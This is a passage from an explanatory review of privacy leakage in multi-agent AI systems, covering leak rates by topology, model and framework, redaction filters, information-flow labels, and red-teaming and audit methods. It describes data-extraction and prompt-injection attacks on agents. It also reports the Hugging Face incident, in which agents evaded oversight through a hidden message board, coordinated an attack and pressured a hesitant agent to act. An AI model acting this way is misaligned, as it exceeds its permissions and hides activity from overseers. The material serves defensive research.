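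A fully connected group is a better test of size because all agents stay one link apart as the group grows. When the group grew from four to six agents, Llama's rate fell by about 4 points and DeepSeek's rose by about 2. Both changes are within the variation between equivalent positions, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that group size matters apart from distance.

### When nobody attacks

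Ogundoyin and Ikram ran their 485 workplace scenarios in six arrangements of agents. The simplest had the original two agents, a coordinator and a worker. The other five spread the same work over more agents, without giving the added agents permission to see the protected item. They ran each arrangement with no attacker, with an attacker outside the system, and with one inside it.

"Surface leakage" is the share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure in any channel. It stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across all arrangements and attackers, but who received the item varied. The table shows how often the item reached at least one added agent when nobody was attacking.

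| Arrangement | Agents | Scenarios in which an added agent received the item (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and worker | 2 | 0 | 0–0.8 |
| Star | 7 | 35.3 | 31.1–39.6 |
| Fully connected | 4 | 45.6 | 41.2–50.0 |
| Fully connected | 7 | 44.1 | 39.8–48.6 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 44.7 | 40.4–49.2 |
| Hierarchy | 7 | 49.9 | 45.5–54.3 |

Attackers changed these rates only slightly, and the highest was 52.2%, for the hierarchy with an attacker inside the system.

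Ogundoyin and Ikram summarise the effect of topology as a rise in the leak rate from 0 to 52.2%. The rate is zero for the system with only its two original agents because there is no added agent to receive anything, so it doesn't show that those two kept the item private. Comparing the larger arrangements with each other is more informative, and their rates ranged from about 34 to 52%.

Those rates also depend on the rule that every added agent is unauthorised. The rule is reasonable here because the scenarios' policies did not allow the agents to disclose the tracked items. But a company usually adds an agent to do work, which may require some private information. If the company updated its permissions, some of the same transfers would be legitimate.

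Adding more agents to the fully connected group made no difference to the rate. This would be surprising if each added agent had its own independent chance of receiving the item. A rate of 45.6% with two added agents implies a chance of about 26% for each, so eight added agents would give a rate of

1 − 0.74⁸ ≈ 0.91.

The actual rate was 44.7%, so agents may tend either to share the item with the whole group or to keep it from all the added agents. Each scenario counts once whether one added agent receives the item or all eight do, so the larger group could still expose the item to more agents.

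The same feature helps explain why the hierarchy did badly here while the tree did well against an attacker. Liu and colleagues measured whether one specific agent obtained a detail, and in a tree that agent is often several links away. Ogundoyin and Ikram measured whether any added agent obtained the item. In their hierarchy, the root passes work through two sub-coordinators to four workers, so an added agent may receive the item just by taking part in a handoff. A tree can therefore protect a secret from a distant agent while exposing it to the agents in between.

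### A rate that should be lower

The results for a third measure in the study by Ogundoyin and Ikram are inconsistent with the study's definitions. "Unauthorised propagation" is the share of scenarios in which the item reached anyone outside the authorised set, including the original agents. Any such scenario contains an unauthorised disclosure and should also count towards surface leakage, so propagation should never exceed surface leakage. But propagation ranged from 84.3 to 86.0%, at least 21 points higher than surface leakage.

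So in more than 100 of the 485 scenarios, the item reached an unauthorised recipient, but the researchers recorded no unauthorised disclosure. They do not explain the difference. The two measures might cover different channels or combine the paired runs of each scenario differently.

The problem makes both percentages unreliable estimates of how often these systems leak. It matters less for comparing topologies, provided the researchers calculated each measure the same way throughout. Surface leakage and propagation each varied by only about 2 points, so both support the conclusion that topology hardly changed whether the item leaked at all.

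### Four models and two frameworks

The main experiment used Qwen3-32B in the orchestration framework LangGraph. Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated it without an attacker on three other models. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of disclosure to added agents among the five larger arrangements.

| Model | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 | 23.5 |
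| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 | 49.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.1 | 65.8 |

None of the models' ranges overlap, so which model is used predicts the leak rate much better than the topology does. Only Qwen leaked most in the hierarchy. For Llama and Gemini, topology changed the rate by little more than 2 points. GPT-5-mini's range is wider, but its outputs varied between runs even at temperature zero, so small differences among its topologies may be noise.

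Gemini's leak rate was low on average, at about 10%, but it varied widely by type of information. In the hierarchy, Gemini disclosed structured items such as phone numbers and salaries to added agents at most 3.7% of the time. The rate was 27.6% for confidential strategy, 36.4% for internal notes and 63.6% for criminal history. A company that handles mostly case notes could therefore have far more leaks than the average suggests.

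The ranking of topologies also changed with the framework. In AutoGen, with the same Qwen model, fully connected groups leaked most, at up to 37.5%, while the hierarchy's rate was 24.7%. In LangGraph, the hierarchy had the highest rate, at 49.9%. AutoGen's rates were lower here, although it leaked most in the researchers' eight-framework comparison, which counted leaks in all channels and not just disclosures to added agents.

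### When a message needs a relay

To find out why the hierarchy behaved so differently, Ogundoyin and Ikram traced the item's path in each run. They identified the first agent to read it from the private records, then used the recorded messages to measure how far that agent was from each added agent. The item could reach a neighbouring added agent directly, but if none of the added agents was a neighbour, another agent had to relay it.

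| Position of the added agents | AutoGen | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| At least one was a neighbour | 34.0% of 341 runs | 55.9% of 297 runs |
| All needed a relay | 2.8% of 144 runs | 60.3% of 126 runs |

The percentages show how often an added agent received the item. The LangGraph results leave out 62 runs in which no agent read the item from the records.

In AutoGen, agents pass information by message, so an agent in the middle has to repeat an item for it to go any further. This need for a relay almost eliminated these disclosures. Liu and colleagues' agents worked in a similar way, and their leak rates also fell with distance. Leak rates did not fall this way in LangGraph, which keeps a shared state that agents further along can read, so a secret may reach them even if nobody repeats it. A shared memory would create the same shortcut in the household.

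A separate count of failed relays in AutoGen fits this explanation. The failure rate was 8.5% in the hierarchy and 12.2% in the star, while fully connected groups need no relays. Ogundoyin and Ikram don't say what these are percentages of. If the 8.5% is of all 485 runs, there were about 41 failures, close to the 45 extra disclosures AutoGen would have had if runs that needed a relay had leaked as often as the others.

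However, relays explain only about 9 of the 25 percentage points between the two frameworks. If relays had made no difference in AutoGen, its rate for the hierarchy would have been 34.0% instead of 24.7%, still well below LangGraph's 49.9%. The researchers acknowledge that scheduling and other differences between the frameworks may also contribute.

They also did not assign runs to the two groups at random, so runs that needed a relay may have differed in other ways. A stronger test would run the hierarchy in LangGraph twice, once with the usual shared state and once with each agent limited to the messages it receives. If shared state is the cause, disclosures that need a relay should fall sharply in the restricted version.

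### Reading a topology diagram

A topology diagram is most useful for comparing two positions in the same system. In the household, D is three links from R. If the agents behaved like Liu and colleagues' Llama agents in a chain, and D tried to extract R's private details, it would get about 5% of them. A direct link for arranging when to open the door would raise this to about 25%. With DeepSeek, the same link would raise it only from about 10% to 14%. The diagram shows that the new link adds risk in both cases, but how much it adds depends on the model.

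Liu and colleagues' results are less useful for choosing a topology for a whole system. They recommend sparse or hierarchical networks that keep likely attackers far from private data and avoid shortcuts around a hub. But their scores include only what the attacker repeats and leave out copies held by the agents in between. Those copies matter if the agents in between are unauthorised, and they are why denser networks did better in the simulation by Gregory and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also do not report how well each group answered its question, so their results don't show how a sparser network would affect performance.

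Changing the model may reduce leaks more than changing the shape of the network. In Liu and colleagues' groups of six agents, replacing the fully connected network with a chain cut Llama's leak rate by about half, from 25.32% to 12.95%. Keeping the fully connected network but replacing Llama with GPT-4o cut it by more than four-fifths, to 4.49%. A designer whose agents must work with other people's agents cannot choose all the models, so they may have to rely on distance between agents instead. Distance will help only if the secret cannot bypass the agents in between through shared memory or state.

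## Which defences control where information goes?

A designer who cannot change the models or the links can still control what passes along each link. A filter can delete private values from every message, or only from messages to recipients who lack permission to have them. Information-flow control instead labels data by who may have it and blocks any message that would send it to anyone else, without searching messages for secrets.

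### Deleting private values

Many existing filters check only what a system tells its user. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested such filters, and an instruction to protect privacy, on tasks chosen to provoke disclosures. With no defence, the leak rate was 48% for final outputs and 31% for internal channels. The privacy instruction lowered the output rate to 19% but reduced internal leakage by about 6%. Output filters lowered the output rate to 1% but had no effect on internal leakage, because they did not check the agents' messages or shared memory.

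The researchers then built an interceptor for those internal channels. It masked every private field the task did not require in that channel, both in messages between agents and in everything agents wrote to memory. They tested it on 120 scenarios in the frameworks CrewAI and LangChain.

| | Without interceptor (%) | With interceptor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal leakage | 31.5 | 2.4 |
| External leakage | 8.2 | 8.1 |
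| Tasks completed | 78.6 | 73.9 |

The interceptor reduced task success by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.2). Most of the failures occurred in scenarios where agents had a legitimate reason to share data.

Ogundoyin and Ikram give two different figures for this drop in task success. One passage repeats the 4.7 points, but another gives 30 to 65 points, which *AgentLeak* does not report. In a separate analysis of 50 scenarios, *AgentLeak* reports that success fell to between 35 and 65% under strict settings. Ogundoyin and Ikram may have mistaken that range of remaining success rates for the size of the drop. If those scenarios also started near 78.6%, the drop was about 14 to 44 points. Strict redaction can therefore reduce success by much more than 4.7 points, depending on the settings and the tasks.

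The interceptor also worked under favourable conditions, because it had a list of each scenario's private fields and of the fields the task required. Operators of real systems rarely have a list of every private fact their agents might mention.

### Detect, decide, transform

Deleting a value everywhere also takes it away from agents that need it. In the household, a filter that removed O's medication schedule from all messages would keep it from C, but H could no longer order refills. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, tries to avoid this by taking the recipient into account. It handles each message in three steps:

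1. It detects values that may be private. Pattern matching and software that recognises names come first, and a language model then looks for private facts expressed in ordinary prose.
2. It decides whether this recipient may have the value, using the permissions for that scenario.
3. It transforms the value if the recipient may not have it, and otherwise leaves the message alone.

RECONS would let H send the schedule to R, but if H sent it to C, RECONS might replace "O takes heart medication at eight" with "O is busy at eight". The replacement depends on the kind of value.

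| Kind of value | Example | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Account number | An encrypted value in the same format, which someone with the key can decrypt |
| Name or address | Patient's name | A made-up substitute, always the same one for the same value |
| Approximate number | Income | The number with random noise added |
| Meaning that depends on context | Diagnosis | Vaguer wording |

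None of the scenarios contained a value suited to the third method, so the researchers tested it only on artificial data.

Vaguer wording is the hardest replacement to get right. The language model that detects private facts also checks each rewrite, and RECONS deletes the value if three attempts fail. In a sample of 35 rewrites, 27 passed at the first attempt and the other 8 failed all three times. When a rewrite changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "a pending legal matter", the model still scored it 0.8, above the threshold of 0.50. This strictness is defensible because a colleague who reads the vaguer phrase still learns that there is a legal problem.

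### What RECONS achieved

Ogundoyin and Ikram adjusted RECONS on 80 of their 485 scenarios and tested it on the other 405, using the six agent arrangements from their topology experiment. Protected values occurred 34,884 times. The permissions forbade 34,581 of these disclosures and allowed 303.

| Filter | Forbidden disclosures that remained (%) | Permitted disclosures that survived (%) |
|---|---|---|
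| None | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| Presidio | 35.5 | 34.7 |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3 | 20.5 |
| RECONS, ignoring the recipient | 29.81 | 100 |
| RECONS | 29.25 | 94.1 |

Presidio is an open-source tool that looks for fixed types of private data and deletes them. Blanket redaction deletes every value the detector finds, so the 20.5% of permitted disclosures that remained were values the detector missed.

The 96.7% in the first row was measured only on values that had already appeared where the permissions forbade them, so it was bound to be high and is not the leak rate of an unprotected team. The 0.0% beside it is probably an error, because without a filter nothing removes the permitted disclosures, and nearly all of them should survive.

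RECONS let through slightly more forbidden disclosures than blanket redaction but kept 4.6 times as many permitted ones. Most of this gain comes from consulting a list of permissions rather than from checking the recipient. The version of RECONS in the fourth row let a field through whenever the scenario allowed its disclosure to anyone, and it kept all 303 permitted disclosures. Checking the recipient as well stopped about 190 more forbidden disclosures but suppressed 18 permitted ones.

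El Yagoubi and colleagues' interceptor also used such a list. They call their method blanket redaction, but it did not redact the fields that a task required, so it resembles the fourth row more than the third.

The test included few scenarios where RECONS could benefit from checking recipients. Only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained any field that the agents could legitimately disclose, and all 303 permitted disclosures come from those 10. The 94.1% is therefore a rough estimate. Checking recipients should matter more in a system like the household, where the same schedule may go to H but not to C. In a preliminary test, the version that ignored recipients let through 50 of 2,092 forbidden values, all of them permitted fields sent to the wrong agent. The full version stopped all 50.

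Neither percentage in the table measures whether agents could still do their work. The researchers applied every filter to the same set of runs, so the results do not show how agents would have responded to an altered message. This matters most for realistic substitutes. An agent might try to send money to an encrypted account number in a valid format, whereas an obvious gap would prompt it to ask.

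Ogundoyin and Ikram scored how well the altered text preserved its meaning. RECONS got 83.5% and blanket redaction got 99.3%. They reasonably don't conclude that blanket redaction is more useful, since text seems to score well if it still reads smoothly after losing information. A better test would measure completed tasks, as El Yagoubi and colleagues did.

### Values the filter never finds

RECONS left 10,116 forbidden disclosures in place.

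| Cause | Cases | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The detector missed the value | 9,657 | 95.5 |
| The recipient was unknown | 452 | 4.5 |
| The value still seemed recognisable after transformation | 7 | 0.07 |

RECONS detected 69.2% of the forbidden values and failed to protect only about 2% of those. The values it missed make up 28% of all forbidden disclosures, so no improvement to the second or third step could have brought the remaining share below that. Blanket redaction also misses values, so the two filters leave nearly the same share of forbidden disclosures.

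The detector finds some kinds of values more easily than others. In development, pattern matching and name recognition found 85% of names and similar values, 65% of values with a fixed format, and 36% of values whose meaning depends on context, such as an internal note. These methods found 85% of the fixed-format values in messages between agents but only 39% of those in tool inputs, perhaps because a bare number in a tool call comes without the words that would identify it.

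Some of these gaps are easy to close. Adding a rule for the format of local phone numbers raised the share that the detector found from 19.6% to 99.3%. No such rule can describe a legal strategy or a family problem, so RECONS relies on its language model to detect these. The model found 39 of 40 examples in a small trial, but in the full test, 55.7% of forbidden values of this kind still got through. This may be partly because the model does not examine tool inputs or tool results. The trial was also too small and selective to predict performance on all the traffic.

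The true share that got through could be even higher, because the researchers used the same language model in the filter and in the evaluation. If the model fails to recognise a paraphrase, the filter lets it through and the evaluation may miss it too.

### When the recipient is unknown

RECONS can identify a recipient only when one agent messages another or reads from shared memory. For final outputs, tool calls, memory writes, logs and files, it falls back on the rule from the fourth row of the results and lets a field through if the scenario allows its disclosure to anyone.

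In the household, this rule would not block anything in R's nightly upload to M. The log has no named recipient, and because H is allowed to have the schedule, RECONS would treat the schedule as a field that R may disclose. An operator could instead block every private value whose recipient is unknown. That would keep private values out of the log, but it would also prevent H from entering drug names in a medicine database. It would be more practical to give each log and tool a fixed list of the people and companies that can read its contents, and treat them all as recipients.

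The researchers also tried using the exposure set to block messages. This stricter rule blocked a value if its recipient was connected, directly or through others, to any agent without permission. It was far too strict. In a small development sample, it would have blocked 14 of the 17 permitted disclosures, so they left it out of RECONS. In the household, it would stop R from telling H about the medication just because H can write to C.

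### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control avoids the detection problem by assuming that anything an agent has read could affect anything it writes, so it doesn't matter whether the agent quotes a secret, paraphrases it or hints at it. Dorothy Denning published the mathematical model behind such systems in 1976.

The simplest version has two labels, "low" for ordinary data and "high" for sensitive data. The household needs more detailed labels, so suppose each label is the set of parties allowed to have the data. The system then works in four steps.

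First, each item gets a label when it enters the system. The schedule's label is {O, R, H}. The delivery address has the label {O, R, H, C, D} because everyone who arranges the parcel needs it.

Second, the system joins labels whenever an agent combines data. The join must be at least as strict as each of the originals, so here it contains only the parties that appear in both:

{O, R, H} ∩ {O, R, H, C, D} = {O, R, H}.

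Third, the system compares a message's label with its recipient. A message from H that draws on both items may go to R but not to C, so the system blocks H's request for a delivery slot.

The fourth step, declassification, is a controlled exception that replaces a strict label with a looser one. For example, O could approve a small program that reads the schedule and produces only a list of busy times, with C added to the list's label. A fixed program is safer here than a language model because it cannot add the name of a drug. C could still infer a routine from the list, so whoever approves the exception must decide whether that is acceptable.

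### What FIDES and CaMeL are for

Costa and colleagues presented FIDES, a system of this kind for agents, in 2025. According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, FIDES updates labels as an agent works and enforces noninterference, the property that secret inputs never change public outputs. It blocked every policy violation on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, and let agents complete more tasks than a simpler method of tracking labels did. Gregory and colleagues cite FIDES and CaMeL, a related system by Debenedetti and colleagues, as uses of information-flow control against prompt injection.

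Prompt injection is a different problem from misrouting. The attack on ServiceNow's agents depended on commands hidden in a support ticket, whereas H pastes the schedule into a message to be helpful. A label that excluded the recipient would stop either message, but the benchmark result is evidence only for prompt injection. AgentDojo also checks only final outputs and includes no teams of agents, as El Yagoubi and colleagues point out, so a perfect score is little evidence about what agents write to one another.

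A guarantee based on labels also depends on conditions that the labels themselves cannot secure:

- Someone must label every private item correctly when it enters the system.
- Every route out of an agent must pass through the check.
- Labels must stay attached when agents store data and read it later.
- Each declassification must release only what its author intended.

The second condition would not have held in the Hugging Face incident, where agents communicated through a message board that nobody had planned. The third is difficult to meet when data leaves the organisation. For example, once C has sent O's address to D, only the delivery company can enforce the label on that address. Ogundoyin and Ikram gave up formal guarantees so that RECONS could work from visible messages, without access to each agent's inner workings.

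### Label creep

The assumption that makes labels reliable also makes them restrictive. Suppose H makes ten tool calls in a morning. The third returns O's schedule, the fourth and fifth use it to order a refill, and the last five arrange a plumber's visit. After the third call, H's memory contains the schedule, so the system gives the strict label to everything H does from then on. It marks eight of the ten calls as sensitive, although only three involve the schedule, and blocks H's messages to C about the plumber.

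This problem is called label creep. An agent's labels only become stricter as it reads more, so an agent that works for long enough may be unable to write to anyone. If a separate agent with its own memory handled refills, it would make the three sensitive calls and H would make the other seven. The share of marked calls would fall from 80% to 30%, and H could write to C again.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* measures how much this kind of design can help. Gregory and colleagues simulated agents without using language models, with two labels and no declassification. They counted a tool call as sensitive if it introduced sensitive data or if the agent making it already held some, and defined the loss of utility for a task as

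sensitive tool calls / all tool calls.

The simulation estimates how far labels spread. This is only a proxy for how many tasks would fail, because a real system would block just some of the marked calls. It would probably still let H look up a plumber's opening hours, for example.

Giving only a few agents access to the sensitive tools reduced the loss in every type of network tested. Spreading the work over more agents also helped, since each agent's memory acted as a separate compartment. Neither change eliminated the problem, because some calls have to use sensitive data, and any later step that depends on their results inherits that data's label.

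Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents will also need declassification. They also mention two ideas from earlier work, hiding sensitive data from the agent and passing on labels only from data that influenced an output. The second could greatly reduce label creep, but it gives up the cautious assumption that made detection unnecessary. Someone would have to determine which parts of a long text influenced a model's answer, and a mistake could release a secret.

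### Why dense networks do well here

The shape of the network also affects label creep. Denser networks in this simulation had less loss, with a rank correlation of −0.96 across nine topologies, but in the extraction experiments, fully connected groups tended to leak the most.

In an extraction test, a direct link between agents brings the attacker closer to the secret, but in the simulation it means the data doesn't have to pass through other agents. Suppose one outer agent in a star network has to send a sensitive result to another. The hub must carry the result, so it takes on the strict label and passes that label to any agent it later sends data to. If the two outer agents had a direct link, the hub would not receive the result.

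When 4 of the 20 tool calls introduced sensitive data, the star network marked about 5 percentage points more calls than an ideal network, the hierarchy about 4 points more and the ring about 3. The fully connected network matched the ideal one. These modest differences come from cooperative agents that never send data to the wrong place.

The ideal network may reconcile the two results. Gregory and colleagues built one for each task, with only the links that task required. It spread labels no further than the fully connected network did, and it can have far fewer links to monitor. A fully connected group of 20 agents has 190 links, whereas a simulated task of 20 tool calls had about 20 dependencies between calls and so needed at most about 20 links.

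A platform could therefore open direct links for a task and close them when the task ends. In the household, H could contact a pharmacy's agent directly while ordering a refill, without involving C, and the pharmacy would have no standing connection to anyone. Nobody has tested this with language models. In the simulation, every dependency was known in advance, but a real agent often discovers during a task whom it needs to contact.

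### Limits that a platform can set

The operator of a platform where many people's agents interact can set rules for all of them, even though it cannot rewrite each agent. There is less evidence for these rules than for filters.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Fewer links | Experiments with an attacker, and a simulation that points the other way |
| Separate memories | An indirect comparison of two frameworks |
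| Limits on activity | In place during attacks on one live platform |
| Reputation scores | In place during the same attacks |
| Limits on forwarding | Proposed, not tested |
| Records of where messages came from | Proposed, not tested |

Removing links has the most evidence of any defence, but its effect depends on what the links are for. A link that no task uses gives an attacker another way in and doesn't spare any agent from relaying data, so removing it should be safe in both kinds of experiment. Removing a link that agents do use forces them to send data through another agent. A minimum cut can identify a small set of links to control, but the operator still has to check which legitimate messages use them.

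The case for separate memories rests on a comparison of relays in AutoGen and LangGraph, which did not isolate the effect of shared state. Separate memories also do not stop an agent from pasting a secret into a message. But they fit the logic of label creep well, and the simulation supports limiting sensitive work to a few agents. The main gap in the evidence is therefore the lack of a direct test with real agents.

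When Microsoft Research's researchers attacked its platform, the platform already made agents wait 30 minutes between posts and limited how many times they could use their tools. The tool limits eventually stopped the request that spread from agent to agent, but all six agents had disclosed private data by then.

A tighter limit might not have helped much, because each agent needed only about four actions to carry out the request, and a limit below that would also prevent most useful work. Limits on activity can reduce the cost of a runaway exchange, but information can leak in a single message.

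Reputation scores could make matters worse by restricting the agents that object to an attack. Agents on the platform voted on one another's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. When the attacker used one agent to start a false rumour about another, an agent that called the discussion a "vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes.

A limit on forwarding would take effect earlier than a limit on activity. If the platform allowed a request to reach at most three agents in a row, the chain would have ended halfway through the test group. This helps less if each agent can contact several others. If each agent forwarded the request to three new agents, it would reach 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents under the same limit, so the platform would also need to limit the number of recipients.

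The platform would have to count the steps itself, because agents reword what they pass on. Charlie turned the attacker's request into friendly questions, so a counter written into the original message would have been lost. A forwarding limit would also do little about ordinary misrouting. The schedule goes from R through H to C in only two steps, and a limit of one step would stop H from passing on anything it had received.

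Provenance records are mainly useful for investigating leaks. They would have let someone trace Charlie's questions to the attacker, but only after Bob had answered. They could also help prevent leaks if another control used them. Ogundoyin and Ikram say that RECONS could identify more recipients if the records showed which agent used the result of a tool call. Similarly, Bob could have refused to answer a stranger if the record attached to Charlie's questions had named the account that prompted them.

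Such a record does not need to contain the private data. An entry could state that H sent C a message that drew on O's medication schedule, and that R had supplied the schedule, without naming the drugs. The entry would still reveal that O takes medication, so the record needs its own list of authorised readers.

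## What does each kind of test miss, and how can the two be combined?

Two kinds of testing help an operator decide where to put filters, labels or limits and find out whether they work. In model-level red-teaming, testers take one agent by itself and try to make it disclose a secret or obey a stranger. Network-level testing examines the connected system, using its interaction graph and records of what its parts send one another.

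In the household, O's medication schedule may go to R and H, but not to the guest, the manufacturer, C or D. The table compares what a tester learns from red-teaming H with what an analyst learns from the graph.

| Question | Red-teaming H | Interaction graph |
|---|---|---|
| How often does H paste the schedule into a request to C? | A measured rate | Only that H could |
| Does H give way if C keeps asking? | A measured rate | Nothing |
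| Where can the schedule go after C? | Nothing | To D |
| Which of H's links needs a filter? | Nothing | The link to C |

Suppose that red-teaming finds that H pastes the schedule into 20% of its requests to C, and that C, when it has the schedule, copies it into half of its bookings. The graph shows that these two links lie on the same route, so D receives the schedule in about

0.20 × 0.50 = 10%

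of deliveries. Without the graph, a tester would have no reason to combine the two rates. Without the rates, an analyst would know only that D could receive the schedule.

A mistake in either part makes the result wrong. If D also has a direct link to R that nobody drew, and R independently discloses the schedule over it 5% of the time, the true rate is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%. The 50% could also be wrong. C will probably leak more in use than in the test if the testers marked the schedule "confidential" but H never does.

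### A leak in two steps

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured a leak of this kind in simulated office work. A user asked an assistant for information. The assistant passed the request to a specialist agent that could read restricted records, then relayed the answer to the user, who had permission to see only some of the fields.

The researchers ran the workflow 90 times, using ten models. The specialist disclosed restricted information in 73 runs, and the assistant forwarded it to the user in 70 of those. The specialist could have asked what the user was entitled to see, but it never did.

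In the 30 runs that involved personnel records, nobody's pay reached the user, but performance ratings reached the user in 21. The agents seem to have recognised pay as confidential without checking who was asking for the other information in the records. A red team that asked the specialist only about pay would have found nothing wrong.

### Does a graph help an auditor?

The same study also directly tested whether an interaction graph helps an auditor find failures. The auditor, an AI agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, examined records of 100 runs from five workflows. Forty-four of the runs contained the failure that their workflow was designed to provoke.

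Ma and colleagues gave the auditor three versions of the task, all with access to the full record. In one, it also had a graph annotated with summaries of the messages and labels for permissions and sources. In another, the graph showed only who sent something to whom, when, and through which channel. In the last, it had no graph. A second model, which did not know the version, judged whether the auditor had identified the failure and how it happened.

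| | Annotated graph | Bare graph | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 44 of 44 | 44 of 44 | 44 of 44 |
| Average input per run (tokens) | 304,377 | 278,635 | 356,637 |
| Average time per run (seconds) | 433.5 | 481.7 | 654.5 |

With the bare graph, the auditor read 21.9% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads) and took 26.4% less time than with no graph. It read less in 76 of the 100 runs. The auditor issued as many commands as it did without the graph and wrote reports of about the same length, so the reduction came from reading less of the record at each step. Ma and colleagues suggest that the graph worked as an index. The times are less reliable than the token counts because the researchers recorded them in separate periods.

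The detection test was too easy to reveal a difference (a ceiling effect). Even with a short prompt, no special tools and no required format, the same model reported a risk in all 44 runs. A perfect score on 44 cases is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 92%, so the graph might improve detection by several percentage points without any difference in these scores. Only 10 of the 44 failures were disclosures of restricted information, and a perfect score on 10 cases is compatible with a rate as low as about 72%.

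A weaker auditor would leave more room for improvement. With the annotated graph, Kimi K2.6 reported a risk in 41 of the 44 runs and Grok 4.20 in only 18. Repeating the test on Kimi without a graph would help show whether the graph made a difference. Grok is a poorer candidate because it often gave its verdict before its tools had returned any results, and a graph would not correct that.

The researchers built each graph from the record of a finished run, so they tested whether it helps an auditor review that run. They did not test whether a graph drawn before a run leads testers to the right agents, which also limits what the result means for planning.

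The format of the auditor's report mattered more than the graph. When the auditor had to cite the exact steps behind each finding, 80 of its 81 findings had citations that someone could look up, compared with 42 of 87 with the short prompt. An operator who delegates an audit to a model should require such citations so that a person can check the findings without rereading hundreds of thousands of tokens.

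### Links that nobody drew

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models by running many agents in parallel, each in its own isolated virtual computer. A diagram of the intended system would have shown no links between the agents, but Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

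According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents left messages for one another in an internal service that they used to install software. If an analyst had diagrammed this service by its purpose, the diagram would show only software flowing from it to each agent. Diagramming what agents could do with the service would add links in the other direction, and it would then look like a memory shared by all the agents. A careful inventory might therefore have included this first unplanned channel, but it could not have included the routes that agents later opened through flaws nobody knew about.

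Recorded traffic can correct a drawing only if whoever sees an unexpected link tells the people who rely on the drawing. Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of the missing link. An agent left the first known message on 12 May, and an internal team noticed message-board activity later that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about this activity. Their team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and by 8 July the agents had created another. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs.

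Tests of single agents could have given a different kind of warning. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Testers could give one agent an impossible task and somewhere to leave notes, then see whether it gives up or looks for help. This would not show what happens when hundreds of agents that look for help find one another. In one case, an agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused. A test that ended there would have recorded good behaviour, but another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

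### A combined assessment

An assessment that uses both kinds of test could proceed in this order:

1. List every person, agent, memory, tool and server, and write down who may have each private item and for what purpose. Record what each service can store, as well as what it is for.
2. Draw the graph, find the exposure set for each item, and mark the links through which the item could leave its authorised recipients.
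3. Red-team the agents on those links first. Give them messages like the ones their neighbours actually write, and vary who asks and how often.
4. Plant invented marker values in the private records, run the whole system on ordinary tasks, and look for the markers in every channel.
5. Compare the links in the recorded traffic with the links in the drawing. Add any that are missing and repeat the second and third steps for them.
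6. Test again after any change of model, orchestration framework or connection.

With a script playing C, the single-agent tests of H also provide the matched baseline that most studies of networks lack.

A marker is most useful if it identifies a particular copy. If R's notes and H's refill records contain different invented drug names, the name that appears in a booking shows which copy leaked. Agents often paraphrase, so the testers also need a model that looks for reworded leaks, or a second run with different values to see what changes.

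Testers can plant leaks to measure how much the monitoring misses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends testing human reviewers this way. Suppose a tester plants 20 leaks among ordinary messages and the reviewers catch 16, or 80%. If they also find 8 real leaks, the true number is probably about 10, provided the planted leaks are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

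Reid and colleagues also advise starting in a controlled environment with few agents and a narrow range of actions, then adding complexity gradually. They suggest introducing faults, such as delayed replies and contradictory results. These faults matter for privacy because an agent that gets no useful answer may try again and send more of the record.

No study has tried this whole sequence. Ma and colleagues tried the later steps of diagnosing a failure, repairing the workflow and testing it again. The original failures recurred in only 3 of 100 new runs across the five workflows, but a fresh audit of those runs reported 30 other problems. In one workflow, the researchers had to revise a new evidence check because it had blocked well-supported reports. A retest should therefore count completed tasks as well as leaks.

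### The household robot

For O's schedule, the links to test are R to G, R to M and H to C. A tester could ask R about O's plans while G is in the room, and ask H to arrange several deliveries. As a marker, the tester could give O an invented drug with an unusual dose time, such as 8:07. The time matters because C could pass it to D without naming the drug.

The link to M is the hardest to check because the robot encrypts what it uploads. An owner who watches the home network would see only that something was sent. O would need the manufacturer's help or, as with the Unitree G1, someone able to record the reports inside the robot.

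A software update from M would be a reason to test R again, even if R seemed to behave as before. O would also have to recalculate the exposure set if D gained a direct link to R for opening the door.

### Who can see enough to test the network?

The household case shows that a sound procedure helps little if the person using it can't see the system. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the rules that bind the agents' owners, and the table applies this distinction to leaks.

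| Who governs the agents | What one organisation can see | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | All the agents, links and logs | The whole system |
| Several organisations under shared rules | Its own agents, and whatever the others agree to share | The whole system in joint tests, or its own agents with simulated partners |
| Nobody governs them all | Its own agents and the messages they exchange | Its own agents against hostile strangers |

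A single organisation can carry out every step, although it still needs the cooperation of any company that supplies its models.

When several organisations take part, each one's logs stop at its own boundary. If an item passes from a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent and then to a pharmacy's, no single log contains the whole route. Reid and colleagues propose shared identities for agents, records that each organisation signs and nobody can secretly alter, and a common environment for joint tests. They also recommend that the participants jointly map which data should cross their boundaries. An organisation without such an agreement can test with imitations of its partners' agents, but the results depend on how well it has guessed their design.

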